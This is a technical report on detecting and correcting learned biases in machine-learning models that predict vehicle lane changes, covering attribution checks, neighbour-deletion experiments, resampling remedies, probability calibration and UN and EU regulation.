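The analyst first checks whether the ranking reflects what the model learned. To do this, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the ranking again. Random weights hold no information about traffic, so a ranking that hardly changes must come mostly from the inputs or the attribution method. Many methods for images fail this kind of check. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) cites 2018 experiments in which attribution maps acted like simple edge detectors and depended on neither the model's weights nor the process that generated the data.

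The check would be useful for Abouras and Elias's ranking, in which the target's x position may rank high only because its values are so large. With gradient × input and a baseline of zero, even a random network would usually rank x first. The analyst should try perhaps twenty sets of random weights, since one random network can resemble the trained one by chance. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a ranking can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

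### Editing one neighbour

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a neighbour is to change that neighbour in a recorded window and run the model again. Three edits are useful, and each has to leave the traffic physically possible.

- **Shift.** The analyst moves the vehicle by the same distance in every frame, for example from 20 to 40 metres behind the target, and recalculates time to collision and any other derived features. An edit to the speed must change the positions too, because a vehicle that travels 2 metres per second faster gains two metres over a one-second window.
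- **Removal.** The analyst enters the missing-neighbour code for all of the vehicle's features and changes its occupancy flag. If there is another vehicle behind the removed one, that vehicle becomes the new left following vehicle, so its values belong in the input instead of the code.
- **Swap.** The analyst takes the neighbour's whole motion from another window with similar speeds. The neighbour's position and speed then fit together, because they come from a real vehicle.

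After each edit, the analyst discards windows in which two vehicles overlap. *CausalVAD* (2026), a study of a model that plans a vehicle's path, deliberately breaks the rule that edited traffic must be possible. It sets the vehicle's own speed to zero or to 100 metres per second, contradicting the recorded positions, and argues that a good model should become less certain or plan worse. This tests whether a model responds to a contradiction, but gives little evidence of what the model relies on in real traffic.

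The analyst should record the change in every class's logit. In an invented example, moving the left following vehicle from 20 to 40 metres behind raises the "left" logit by 0.9, "keep" by 0.1 and "right" by 0.2. The "left" logit rises by 0.8 more than the "keep" logit, which multiplies the odds of a left change over lane keeping by about 2.2. An equal rise in all three logits would not be evidence that the model's predictions depend on that vehicle.

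### Experiments with deleted road users

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested removal on a large scale with models that predict the path of an automated car. The study used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings from such cars. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked the road users that could influence the car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% did. The rule was deliberately cautious, and 24% of the relevant road users were marked by only one person.

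The researchers then deleted road users from the scenes. If they delete only irrelevant ones, the car's true path should still be correct, so a good model's predictions should stay the same. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. The table shows how much the error in a single scene changed, in either direction, averaged over all the models.

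| Deleted road users | Average change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. Most of this change was not visible in average accuracy. For a model called MultiPath++, the typical change in a single scene was 0.141 metres, but the error fell in 43.0% of scenes, which offset much of the increase in the others, so the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. An analyst who edits neighbouring road users should therefore look at the changes in each window.

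Deleting relevant road users changed the error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones, so the models did distinguish between the two to some extent. It is unclear how much of the effect is a learned bias. A scene that has lost most of its road users is unusual, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that models may handle such scenes badly. They also found cases where a model seemed to use other vehicles to infer where the road was, and predicted impossible routes once those vehicles were removed. Editing one neighbour at a time greatly reduces the problem of unusual scenes.

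Several later projects build on this idea. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) presents a model with a separate network that estimates which road users influence each other and suppresses information from the rest. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes judging traffic simulators by how they handle the road users that affect the automated car.

Jost and colleagues repeated the deletions with two newer models, MTR and EDA. Deleting irrelevant road users changed MTR's error by 12.7% and EDA's by 17.0%, while deleting relevant ones changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. This looks like progress since 2022, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the models and training data differ. Neighbours clearly affected these models' predictions, unlike in the driving results from *You Mostly Walk Alone*. In scenes with at most 24 road users, removing all the neighbours raised MTR's error from 0.70 to 0.89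 metres.

One study trained a model, QEANet, with five different random seeds and used Shapley values to find which neighbours made its predictions more accurate. Each gave the same kind of test, a single trained model produced consistent answers across repeated runs, but the five models agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. An edit test on one model therefore can't show what a retrained version would rely on, even with the same data and design.

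Keeping only the helpful neighbours lowered QEANet's error from 1.05 to 0.96 metres, compared with 1.12 metres without any neighbours. This result deserves some caution because the researchers identified the helpful neighbours by comparing predictions with the true path. Selecting neighbours this way would produce some improvement even if each one's contribution were random.

### Why deletion tests differ by class

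Analysts also use deletion to judge a whole ranking. Baer and colleagues measure this with the degradation score. They replace the highest-ranked inputs one step at a time and record the predicted probability of the class after each step, then do the same starting from the lowest-ranked inputs. The score is the average gap between the two curves over m steps:

DS = (1/m) Σ (pᵢ, lowest first − pᵢ, highest first)

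A score near 1 means that the high-ranked inputs matter far more than the low-ranked ones. Zero means that the order makes no difference, and a negative score means that the ranking is the wrong way round. To show differences between classes, they subtract a penalty Δ, which is half the average absolute difference between the scores of all pairs of classes:

adjusted DS = mean DS − αΔ

The paper sets α to 1. In an invented driving example, the scores are 0.30 for "left", 0.02 for "keep" and 0.28 for "right". The mean is 0.20, the penalty is 0.09 and the adjusted score is 0.11. If the analyst averaged over all windows instead of over classes, at highD's ratio of 250 "keep" windows to one "left" and one "right", the mean would be only 0.02, and a ranking that works well for lane changes would look useless.

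Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods (gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion) on four public time-series datasets, using two kinds of neural network. They took up to 300 test examples from each class and replaced up to half of each series. These are the results for one network, InceptionTime, with occlusion scores and zero as the replacement value.

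| Dataset | Classes | Mean score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 2 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 2 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 2 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

For FordA, the two figures imply that one class scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. Class imbalance can't explain this, because 51% of the training examples belong to one class and 49% to the other. (The smaller penalty for ElectricDevices may be misleading, since averaging over 21 pairs of classes can hide large differences between a few of them.)

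A likely explanation is that the network associates zeros with one class. Replacing values with zeros in an example of that class then doesn't change the prediction, whatever order they are replaced in, so both curves stay flat and the score is zero even if the ranking is correct. The best replacement value also varied between datasets and networks, which fits this explanation.

If zero marks a missing neighbouring vehicle, a driving model that predicts "keep lane" on an empty road will keep predicting it as the analyst deletes neighbours one by one by setting their values to zero. The deletion test would then fail for "keep lane" but might still work for lane changes. The analyst can instead replace the values in a lane-keeping window with values from lane-change windows, and vice versa, so that each edit has a chance of changing the prediction.

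In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) created artificial data so that they knew where the useful signal was. Each series had 150 time steps of random noise, with a level shift, pulse, wave or upward slope added at a random place. The two classes were the same size and differed only in the signal's height or length. This gave eight datasets, on which the researchers compared the deletion test with a direct measure of how well the attribution scores located the signal.

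Both measures differed by class, but usually in opposite directions. The scores located the taller or longer signal better in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion test gave better results for the class with the smaller signal in six. Within each class, the two measures were at most weakly correlated (−0.18 to 0.29).

This doesn't prove the deletion test is wrong. A network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, so a correct attribution may cover only a small part of the signal. Deletion measures what changes the model's output, so it suits an analyst who wants to know whether the model uses a feature. But neither 2025 study supports treating a difference between classes in a deletion test as evidence of class imbalance, because such differences also appear when the classes are balanced.

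### Counterfactual examples

An analyst can also run the edit test in reverse, by searching for the smallest edit to an input that changes the prediction. The edited input is called a counterfactual example. For instance, a lane-change model might switch from "change right" to "keep lane" when the right preceding vehicle is moved 8 metres further ahead.

In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such examples help people notice a bias. They trained an image classifier to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately biased it so that vehicles on the left also influenced its decision. Forty volunteers who were familiar with deep learning each saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions. Half of the volunteers also saw an edited version of each image that reversed the decision. All the volunteers then predicted the classifier's decisions for 12 new images and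 described its behaviour in their own words.

| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual images | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 52.5% | 0% |

With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% is about 41% to 85%, but the difference from the control group is still convincing. Counting everyone who used the word "left" is a crude measure, but nobody in the control group used it in this way. Zemni and colleagues also made half of the model's decisions in each set of images wrong to make its errors easier to notice. An analyst looking at randomly chosen windows from an accurate model would see far fewer errors.

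*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes a later method, GIFT, in which a language model reads descriptions of many counterfactual images and suggests possible causes of a decision. To check each cause, the software adds or removes it in other images and measures how often the decision changes. Heavy traffic in the left lane had just under half the largest possible effect. Zablocki reports that everyone found the bias with these explanations, but gives no group size.

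Counterfactuals do not always help. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a simulated motorway task and explained which other actions would have avoided them. The explanations did not make non-experts any better at diagnosing or correcting the failures. This result may differ from *OCTET*'s because of the participants' experience or the type of explanation.

### Testing for harm on other roads

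If the edits show that the model uses a feature, the next step is to test whether this makes its predictions worse at new recording sites. The analyst leaves whole sites out of training, trains one model with the feature and one without it, and compares the two models on the sites left out. The table gives invented recall figures for left lane changes.

| Model | Sites used in training | New sites |
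|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 90% | 74% |
| Without the feature | 87% | 81% |

Here the feature raises recall by three points at the familiar sites and lowers it by seven at the new ones, as we would expect of a learned bias. If recall at the new sites were 74% with the feature and 71% without it, the feature would be useful there too, and the new sites would just be harder.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) show in *ControlledShifts* why a comparison model is necessary. They used about 45,000 Waymo scenes and held out 15% that differed from the rest in one respect, such as having an unusual road layout. They compared four full models with a simple one that receives only the target vehicle's past motion. The figures show how much higher the error at the end of the predicted path was in the held-out scenes.

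| Held-out scenes | Simple model | Full models |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.2% | −0.7% to 1.3% |
| Many irrelevant road users, then deleted | 12.3% | 21.3% to 27.4% |
| Difficult interactions | 3.0% | 8.1% to 21.2% |
| Different road layouts | −4.6% | 7.6% to 36.6% |

The simple model never receives other road users as input, so deleting them can't affect it. Its 12.3% increase must therefore come from harder scenes, and perhaps half of the full models' increase does too. With different road layouts, the simple model improved, so those scenes were probably easier, but all four full models did worse. The researchers trained each model only once per selection, so chance could explain some of the differences between the full models.

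Removing a feature properly means removing everything that contains the same information. For the distance to the left following vehicle, this includes time to collision, any averages over time and the occupancy flag. If accuracy stays the same after retraining, the feature was unnecessary, but only the edit test can show whether the original model uses it.

Testing on a second dataset is stricter than testing at new sites in the original dataset, but the results are harder to interpret. The analyst first has to give both datasets the same label rule, frame rate and code for missing neighbours. Even then, a model trained on highD may do worse on exiD because drivers behave differently near ramps.

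Class shares also affect the comparison. A model that finds 90% of left changes and mistakes 0.2% of lane-keeping windows for left changes has an F1 of 75% for left changes when the ratio of lane keeping to left and right changes is 250:1:1, but 94% when it is 8:1:1. Macro-F1 could therefore differ between sites even if the model performs equally well at both. The analyst should weight the test windows to the same class shares at every site, and report recall and the false-alarm rate for each class as well as macro-F1.

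Each difference also needs a confidence interval, which the analyst can get from a bootstrap over whole vehicles. Scoring both models on the same vehicles removes much of the noise, because a lane change that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

### Testing whether imbalance is the cause

To test the third claim, the analyst trains the same network on data with natural class shares and on data with balanced ones, each time with and without the suspect feature. All the training sets have the same total size, and the analyst repeats each combination with several seeds. Class imbalance is a plausible cause only if the reliance on the feature changes with the class shares. If the reliance stays the same, something else is the cause, perhaps the choice of sites or the missing-neighbour code.

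The raw change in a logit is not a fair measure of reliance here. A model trained on few lane changes may have smaller weights for every feature, so all its logits would respond less. It is better to measure what share of the model's total response to neighbours belongs to the suspect one:

share = |Δ suspect| / Σ |Δ neighbour|

Each Δ is the average change in the contrast between left and keep when the analyst makes the same kind of swap for one neighbour. The sum covers all eight neighbours.

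A natural training set contains far fewer lane changes than a balanced one of the same total size, so a difference in how much the classifiers rely on a feature could come from the class ratio or from the small number of lane changes. A third training set, with classes of equal size but only as many lane changes as the natural set, can separate the two explanations.

### A plan for the distance to the left following vehicle

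In a highD model, a distant or missing left following vehicle could raise the score for "change left" either because the driver has room or because of the edge of the picture. The plan below uses highD's 80:1:1 class ratio at a three-second horizon. The set sizes, limits and results are illustrative.

The analyst builds three training sets from the site that supplied most of the recordings, taking one window per vehicle at random within each class. The natural set has 8,000 lane-keeping windows and 100 for each kind of lane change. The balanced set has the same total, 8,200 windows, divided equally among the classes. The small balanced set has 100 windows per class. The analyst trains on each set with and without the feature, using ten seeds each time, which produces 60 models.

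The other five sites are for testing. Judging by Wang and Gao's count for the main site, they probably contain only about a thousand lane changes. If 450 of these are left changes and the two models disagree on a tenth of them, the 95% interval for the difference in recall is about three percentage points either way, so the limit for harm can't be much stricter than five points. Before training, the analyst writes down which results would clear the model.

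| Claim | Measurement | The model is clear if |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Change in left minus keep when the vehicle moves from 20 to 40 metres behind | The whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Harm | Gain in left recall and in macro-F1 at new sites after removing the feature | Both intervals lie below 5 points |
| Imbalance as the cause | Difference in the reliance share between natural and balanced training | The whole interval lies within 5 points of zero |

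If an interval crosses a limit, the test is inconclusive. The model doesn't have to pass every test. If it uses the distance but passes the harm test, that use is probably legitimate, and the reason for it matters much less.

The models trained on equal classes predict lane changes more readily, which would distort the comparison of recall. To correct for this, the analyst subtracts log 80, or about 4.4, from those models' "left" and "right" logits. Suppose the results are then as follows.

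| Training set | Reliance share | Left recall with the feature | Left recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 8,200 windows | 38% | 65% | 74% |
| Balanced, 8,200 windows | 21% | 83% | 84% |
| Balanced, 300 windows | 36% | 63% | 71% |

Removing the feature improves the naturally trained model by nine points, with an interval of about three points either way, so the model's reliance on the feature is harmful. For the model trained on the large balanced set, removing the feature gains only one point, which passes the recall test. The reliance share is also 17 points lower, so the mix of training examples matters. But the small balanced set produces almost the same reliance as the natural one, even though its classes are equal. The likely cause is therefore the small number of lane changes, not the class ratio. A share near 21% for the small balanced set would have suggested that the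 ratio was the cause, and a share near 38% for all three sets would have ruled out class imbalance.

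## What should be done about a confirmed bias before the model is used?

Once tests have confirmed a bias, an engineer can change the training examples, the inputs or the rule that turns the model's scores into predictions. The right choice depends on the cause. If a model relies too heavily on the left following vehicle because the recordings contain too few lane changes, balancing the classes won't add new examples of them. Balancing also makes the predicted probability of a lane change far too high for ordinary traffic, so the engineer has to correct that probability before a vehicle acts on it.

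| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | The cost of errors on each class | Coincidences in the recorded lane changes |
| Undersampling | The number of lane-keeping windows | The number of lane changes |
| Oversampling | How often training repeats each lane change | The number of different lane changes |
| Synthetic examples | The space between recorded lane changes | The range of roads and drivers |
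| Ensemble | Chance differences between models | Biases that all the models share |
| New thresholds | How readily the model predicts a class | The weight of every feature |
| Relative position | Access to a site's coordinates | Other clues to the site, such as typical speeds |
| "No vehicle" flag | Confusion between distant and absent vehicles | The reason the vehicle is absent |
| More recordings | The range of examples | Old patterns, if the old data still dominate |

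### Weights, resampling and ensembles

Giving a left-lane-change window 250 times the weight of a lane-keeping window has the same effect on the average loss as copying it 250 times. Undersampling instead discards lane-keeping windows, including some that contradict a misleading pattern.

Combining these remedies can overcorrect the imbalance. The effective balance between classes in training depends on each class's number of examples multiplied by its weight. Suppose an engineer adds synthetic examples to reduce a ratio of 250:1:1 to 25:1:1, then gives lane changes a weight of 250 based on the original counts. Each kind of lane change now counts ten times as much as lane keeping. Calculating the weights after resampling avoids this.

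An ensemble can use the lane-keeping windows that undersampling would discard. Each model trains on all the lane changes and a different random selection of lane-keeping windows, and the engineer averages the predictions. Westny, Frisk and Olofsson (2021), in *Vehicle Behavior Prediction and Generalization Using Imbalanced Learning Techniques*, tried this on NGSIM's two freeways. On a balanced test set, accuracy rose from 81.9% with one model to 83.3% with five, and adding more models hardly helped. For comparison, they ran another group's path-prediction model without balancing the data, and it recognised 99.6% of lane-keeping windows but only 59.8% of left changes and 43.1% of right changes.

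All the models in such an ensemble learn from the same lane changes, so averaging can't remove a bias that comes from that data. When Westny and colleagues trained on US 101 and tested on I-80, one model recognised 34.3% of lane-keeping windows and five models together recognised 47.4%, so the ensemble still predicted a lane change in more than half of them.

### Synthetic lane changes

The usual way to create new examples is SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). It takes a recorded example x of a rare class and a similar example x′ of the same class, then places a new one on the straight line between them:

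x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1

In *An improved learning-based LSTM approach for lane change intention prediction*, Shi and Zhang (2021) adapted SMOTE to sequences of vehicle motion. They tuned it with the Grey Wolf Optimizer, a search algorithm, and combined it with bagging, which trains several models on different samples. They reported good F1 and geometric-mean scores on two benchmark datasets. Such scores show whether a model recognises more lane changes, but not which features it uses.

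Interpolation can also describe impossible traffic, as in this invented example.

| Input | One lane change | Another lane change | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to preceding | 20 m | 60 m | 40 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 12 s | 7 s |
| Gap to left following | 500 m (code for "missing") | 20 m | 260 m |
| Left following vehicle present | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

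The gap and closing speed at the midpoint are possible, but they imply a time to collision of 5.3 seconds, not 7. The left following vehicle is 260 metres away and half present. An engineer can avoid both problems by interpolating only the raw motion, and only between windows with the same occupied positions, then recalculating the derived features.

Shi and colleagues interpolate between computed features, such as curvature radii and low time-to-collision statistics, so their synthetic examples probably contain similar contradictions. They also remove Tomek links, which are pairs of nearest neighbours from different classes. This makes the classes easier to separate, but some of the removed windows could be the exceptions that correct a misleading pattern.

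Together with class weights and new thresholds, these steps raised recall on highD by about 37% for left changes and 32% for right changes. Shi and colleagues report only the combined effect, so it is unclear which step helped most. They left exiD alone because they considered it balanced enough.

Their final model, published in December 2025, feeds the output of an LSTM into LightGBM along with the other features. The table shows its macro-F1, in per cent, at sites left out of training. The paper gives two different sets of scores for LightGBM alone.

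| Recordings, horizon | Combined model | LightGBM, introduction | LightGBM, results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| highD, 2 s | 91.2 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| highD, 3 s | 83.5 | 78.2 | 87.6 |
| exiD, 1 s | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| exiD, 2 s | 82.0 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| exiD, 3 s | 76.1 | 71.3 | 78.2 |

The combined model is two to three points better at one second. At three seconds on highD, it is either five points better or four points worse, depending on which LightGBM score is correct. The paper's detailed results don't settle this, because the table for the combined model repeats the LSTM's scores.

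In *CBANet*, Alhamdan, Alosaimi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with SMOTE and class weights to recognise harsh braking, acceleration and turning. They measured macro-F2, which is like macro-F1 but gives recall more weight. The model scored 0.907 on a random split of the windows, and 0.879 both on unseen driving sessions and on unseen drivers. They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model classifies well, but it lowered macro-F2 to 0.830 or less. They attribute this to SMOTE and class weights having already dealt with most of the imbalance.

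The small drop for unseen drivers is encouraging, but all 20 drivers followed the same 17-kilometre urban route in the same type of car, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform on other roads. The labels also come from thresholds on the vehicle's own signals, such as deceleration beyond 0.35 g for harsh braking. The model's inputs are the same kind of signals, so it may largely be reproducing the labelling rule, like the risk classifiers in the Athens simulator study.

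### Changing the inputs

If a model has memorised locations, rebalancing is unlikely to help much, because the coordinates stay in the input. Westny and colleagues instead describe the target vehicle's sideways position relative to its lane:

d = 2(y − y_left)/w − 1

Here y is the vehicle's sideways position, y_left is the position of the left lane marking and w is the lane width. d is −1 at the left marking, 0 in the centre and 1 at the right marking, so it has the same meaning on every road. They add the sideways distance from the vehicle's starting point, because d alone can't distinguish a vehicle that has just changed lane and is continuing in the same direction from one that is turning back.

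One way to handle missing neighbours is to enter a synthetic vehicle that travels at the target's speed. This avoids extreme values, but the model can't tell the synthetic vehicle from a real one. A "no vehicle" flag distinguishes them, but it also makes it easier for the model to rely on absence, which is harmful if vehicles are absent from the data only because they are outside the camera's view. A second flag for positions outside the view would separate them from positions that are actually empty.

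New inputs can introduce their own biases. Westny and colleagues gave their model inputs for whether there was a lane on each side and what type of vehicle the target was. The table shows recall for the five-model ensemble on the freeway that was not in its training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lane and vehicle type included | Left | Keep | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 101 | I-80 | No | 82.3% | 47.4% | 93.3% |
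| US 101 | I-80 | Yes | 79.2% | 60.6% | 90.0% |
| I-80 | US 101 | No | 79.7% | 78.3% | 69.5% |
| I-80 | US 101 | Yes | 70.7% | 89.9% | 60.6% |

The extra inputs mostly helped on I-80, but on US 101 they raised the model's miss rate for lane changes in each direction by about nine percentage points. Westny and colleagues suggest that the absence of a neighbouring lane is a sign of lane keeping on I-80 but often isn't on US 101, which has an extra lane for entering and exiting traffic. If so, the model learned a bias from an input they had added to help it on new roads.

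If a model predicts an exit from a short gap to the right preceding vehicle, the distance to the next exit may be a better input. Shi and colleagues include such distances for exiD, though they don't publish results without them. The vehicle would need a map to get the distance, and the training data would have to include roads both with and without exits. Otherwise, training would do little to shift the model from the gap to the new input.

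### More recordings

If a shortage of lane changes caused the bias, recording more of them is the most direct remedy and probably the most expensive. Random errors in a model's weights shrink with the square root of the number of rare events, so halving the errors takes four times as many lane changes. HighD contains about 670 lane changes per hour of footage, so 33,000 more would require about 50 hours.

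Another 50 hours of recording at the same sites would reduce chance errors but keep anything peculiar to those sites. Recording where the suspected pattern is likely to fail would be better. In the exit example, this means stretches without exits where drivers often stay in lane despite a short gap on the right. These lane-keeping windows are as important as new lane changes.

### Correcting the probabilities

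A model trained on equal classes gives probabilities for an imaginary road on which a third of all windows precede a left change. To convert them for a real road, the engineer multiplies each probability by the ratio of the class's share in use to its share in training, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_use(c | x) = p(c | x) r(c) / Σₖ p(k | x) r(k), where r(c) = share in use / share in training

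If training used class weights, the share in training is the effective one, after weighting.

Abouras and Elias's one-second counts for highD give natural shares of 0.41% left, 99.10% keep and 0.49% right. If a model trained on balanced classes predicts 90% left, 8% keep and 2% right for a window, the engineer can correct these probabilities by multiplying each by its natural share and dividing by the sum of the products. The training shares are equal, so they cancel out. With unrounded natural shares, the products are 0.373%, 7.928% and 0.010%, which makes the corrected probability of a left lane change about 4.5%.

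| Probabilities | Left | Keep | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Corrected for highD's class shares | 4.5% | 95.4% | 0.1% |
| Corrected for exiD's class shares | 20.4% | 79.3% | 0.3% |

A vehicle that acted on the uncorrected 90% would brake for a lane change that is quite unlikely. The correction shifts the log-odds by a constant, so it doesn't change how much the model relies on any feature.

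The formula is valid only if, within each class, the mix of gaps, speeds and other features is the same in training and in use. Random undersampling and plain copying preserve this mix, but SMOTE, removing Tomek links and taking one window per vehicle all change it. Moving to another type of road also changes it, so the exiD row is only a rough guide for a model trained on highD. The model's probabilities must also be accurate for the balanced data. If either condition fails, the engineer can instead adjust the probabilities to match the outcomes in a separate set of windows with natural class shares.

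### Choosing a threshold

After the correction, "keep lane" is the most probable class in almost every window, so a vehicle that acted only on the most probable class would react to very few lane changes. The threshold for acting should depend on the consequences of the two errors. If C_miss is the cost of missing a left change and C_false is the cost of a false alarm, the vehicle should respond when

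p(left) > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The vehicle should respond to the example window if a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 3.2%, but not if a miss is only ten times as bad, which sets it at 9.1%. Shi and colleagues choose their thresholds to improve macro-F1 and recall, which don't take into account how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Lowering the decision threshold leaves a learned bias in place and can make it more harmful. If the model wrongly associates short gaps with lane changes, a lower threshold will produce more false alarms wherever short gaps are common.

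### Evidence before use

Developers should count errors by class on test data that keeps the natural class proportions, then convert the counts to errors per hour of driving. Suppose a classifier classifies the behaviour of four vehicles once per second, making 14,400 predictions an hour. At the lane-change rate in highD, these vehicles would make about 98 lane changes in that hour. With a recall of 90% and false alarms in 0.1% of lane-keeping windows, the classifier would miss about ten of them and raise about 14 false alarms.

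The consequences of these errors vary. Missing a lane change 10 metres ahead could leave too little time to brake, while missing one 80 metres ahead may not matter. A false alarm could cause hard braking that endangers the vehicle behind. Simulating the vehicle's response to each error would show which ones matter. The serious ones are rare, so small tests can miss them. If none of 300 lane changes at a new site leads to a dangerous miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

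Developers should also check the calibration of the corrected probabilities separately for each class and site. For example, among windows with a predicted probability of about 5% for "left", about 5% should precede a left change. Good calibration isn't enough on its own, because a model that gave every highD window the same natural class shares would be well calibrated overall, but its predictions would not distinguish one window from another.

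The analyst should repeat the bias tests after any change to the model, because a retrained model may switch to another feature with similar information, such as the left following vehicle's speed instead of its distance. The final test should use at least one site that was not used for training or for choosing the remedy. If the model still fails there, its developers could limit it to the types of road where it has passed the tests, or not use it at all.

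### Standards and type approval

Two standards apply to this kind of failure. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI, including through "output insufficiencies", according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. A trained model's poor predictions on unfamiliar roads seem to fit that description. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate for some situations.

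In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), one of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

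The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to incorporate into their own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the draft's contents, which include a safety management system, a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), requirements for the test environment, and monitoring after release. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that both regulations rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore probably present the evidence on class errors, calibration and learned bias in its safety case.

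Approval authorities may find such evidence hard to judge. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles noted that these authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing machine-learning development. A separate UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again. This would include a classifier retrained to remove a bias.

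Cruise recalled automated vehicles in 2023, and Zoox did so in 2025, after their software mispredicted how other vehicles would move. The recalls show that prediction errors can be safety defects, but they do not show that class imbalance or a learned bias caused those errors.

### The EU AI Act

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as explained in Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector*. The EU's type-approval rules for automated driving systems include criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, especially those from simulation.

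The AI Act has more specific rules on data. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must examine them for possible biases. These rules don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. However, *Article 109*, on the European Commission's website, amends *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which covers vehicle safety, so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until those rules include the data requirements, Article 10 does not bind vehicle manufacturers directly.

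The 2026 changes to the Act did not close this gap. The European Union's amending regulation allows limits on some of the Act's requirements for products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, but vehicles are in Section B. The new date of 2 August 2028, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, is also for AI in Section A products and so does not apply to vehicles.

If an employer uses the classifier to rate its drivers, however, the data rules could apply directly from 2 December 2027, because the Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk in their own right.
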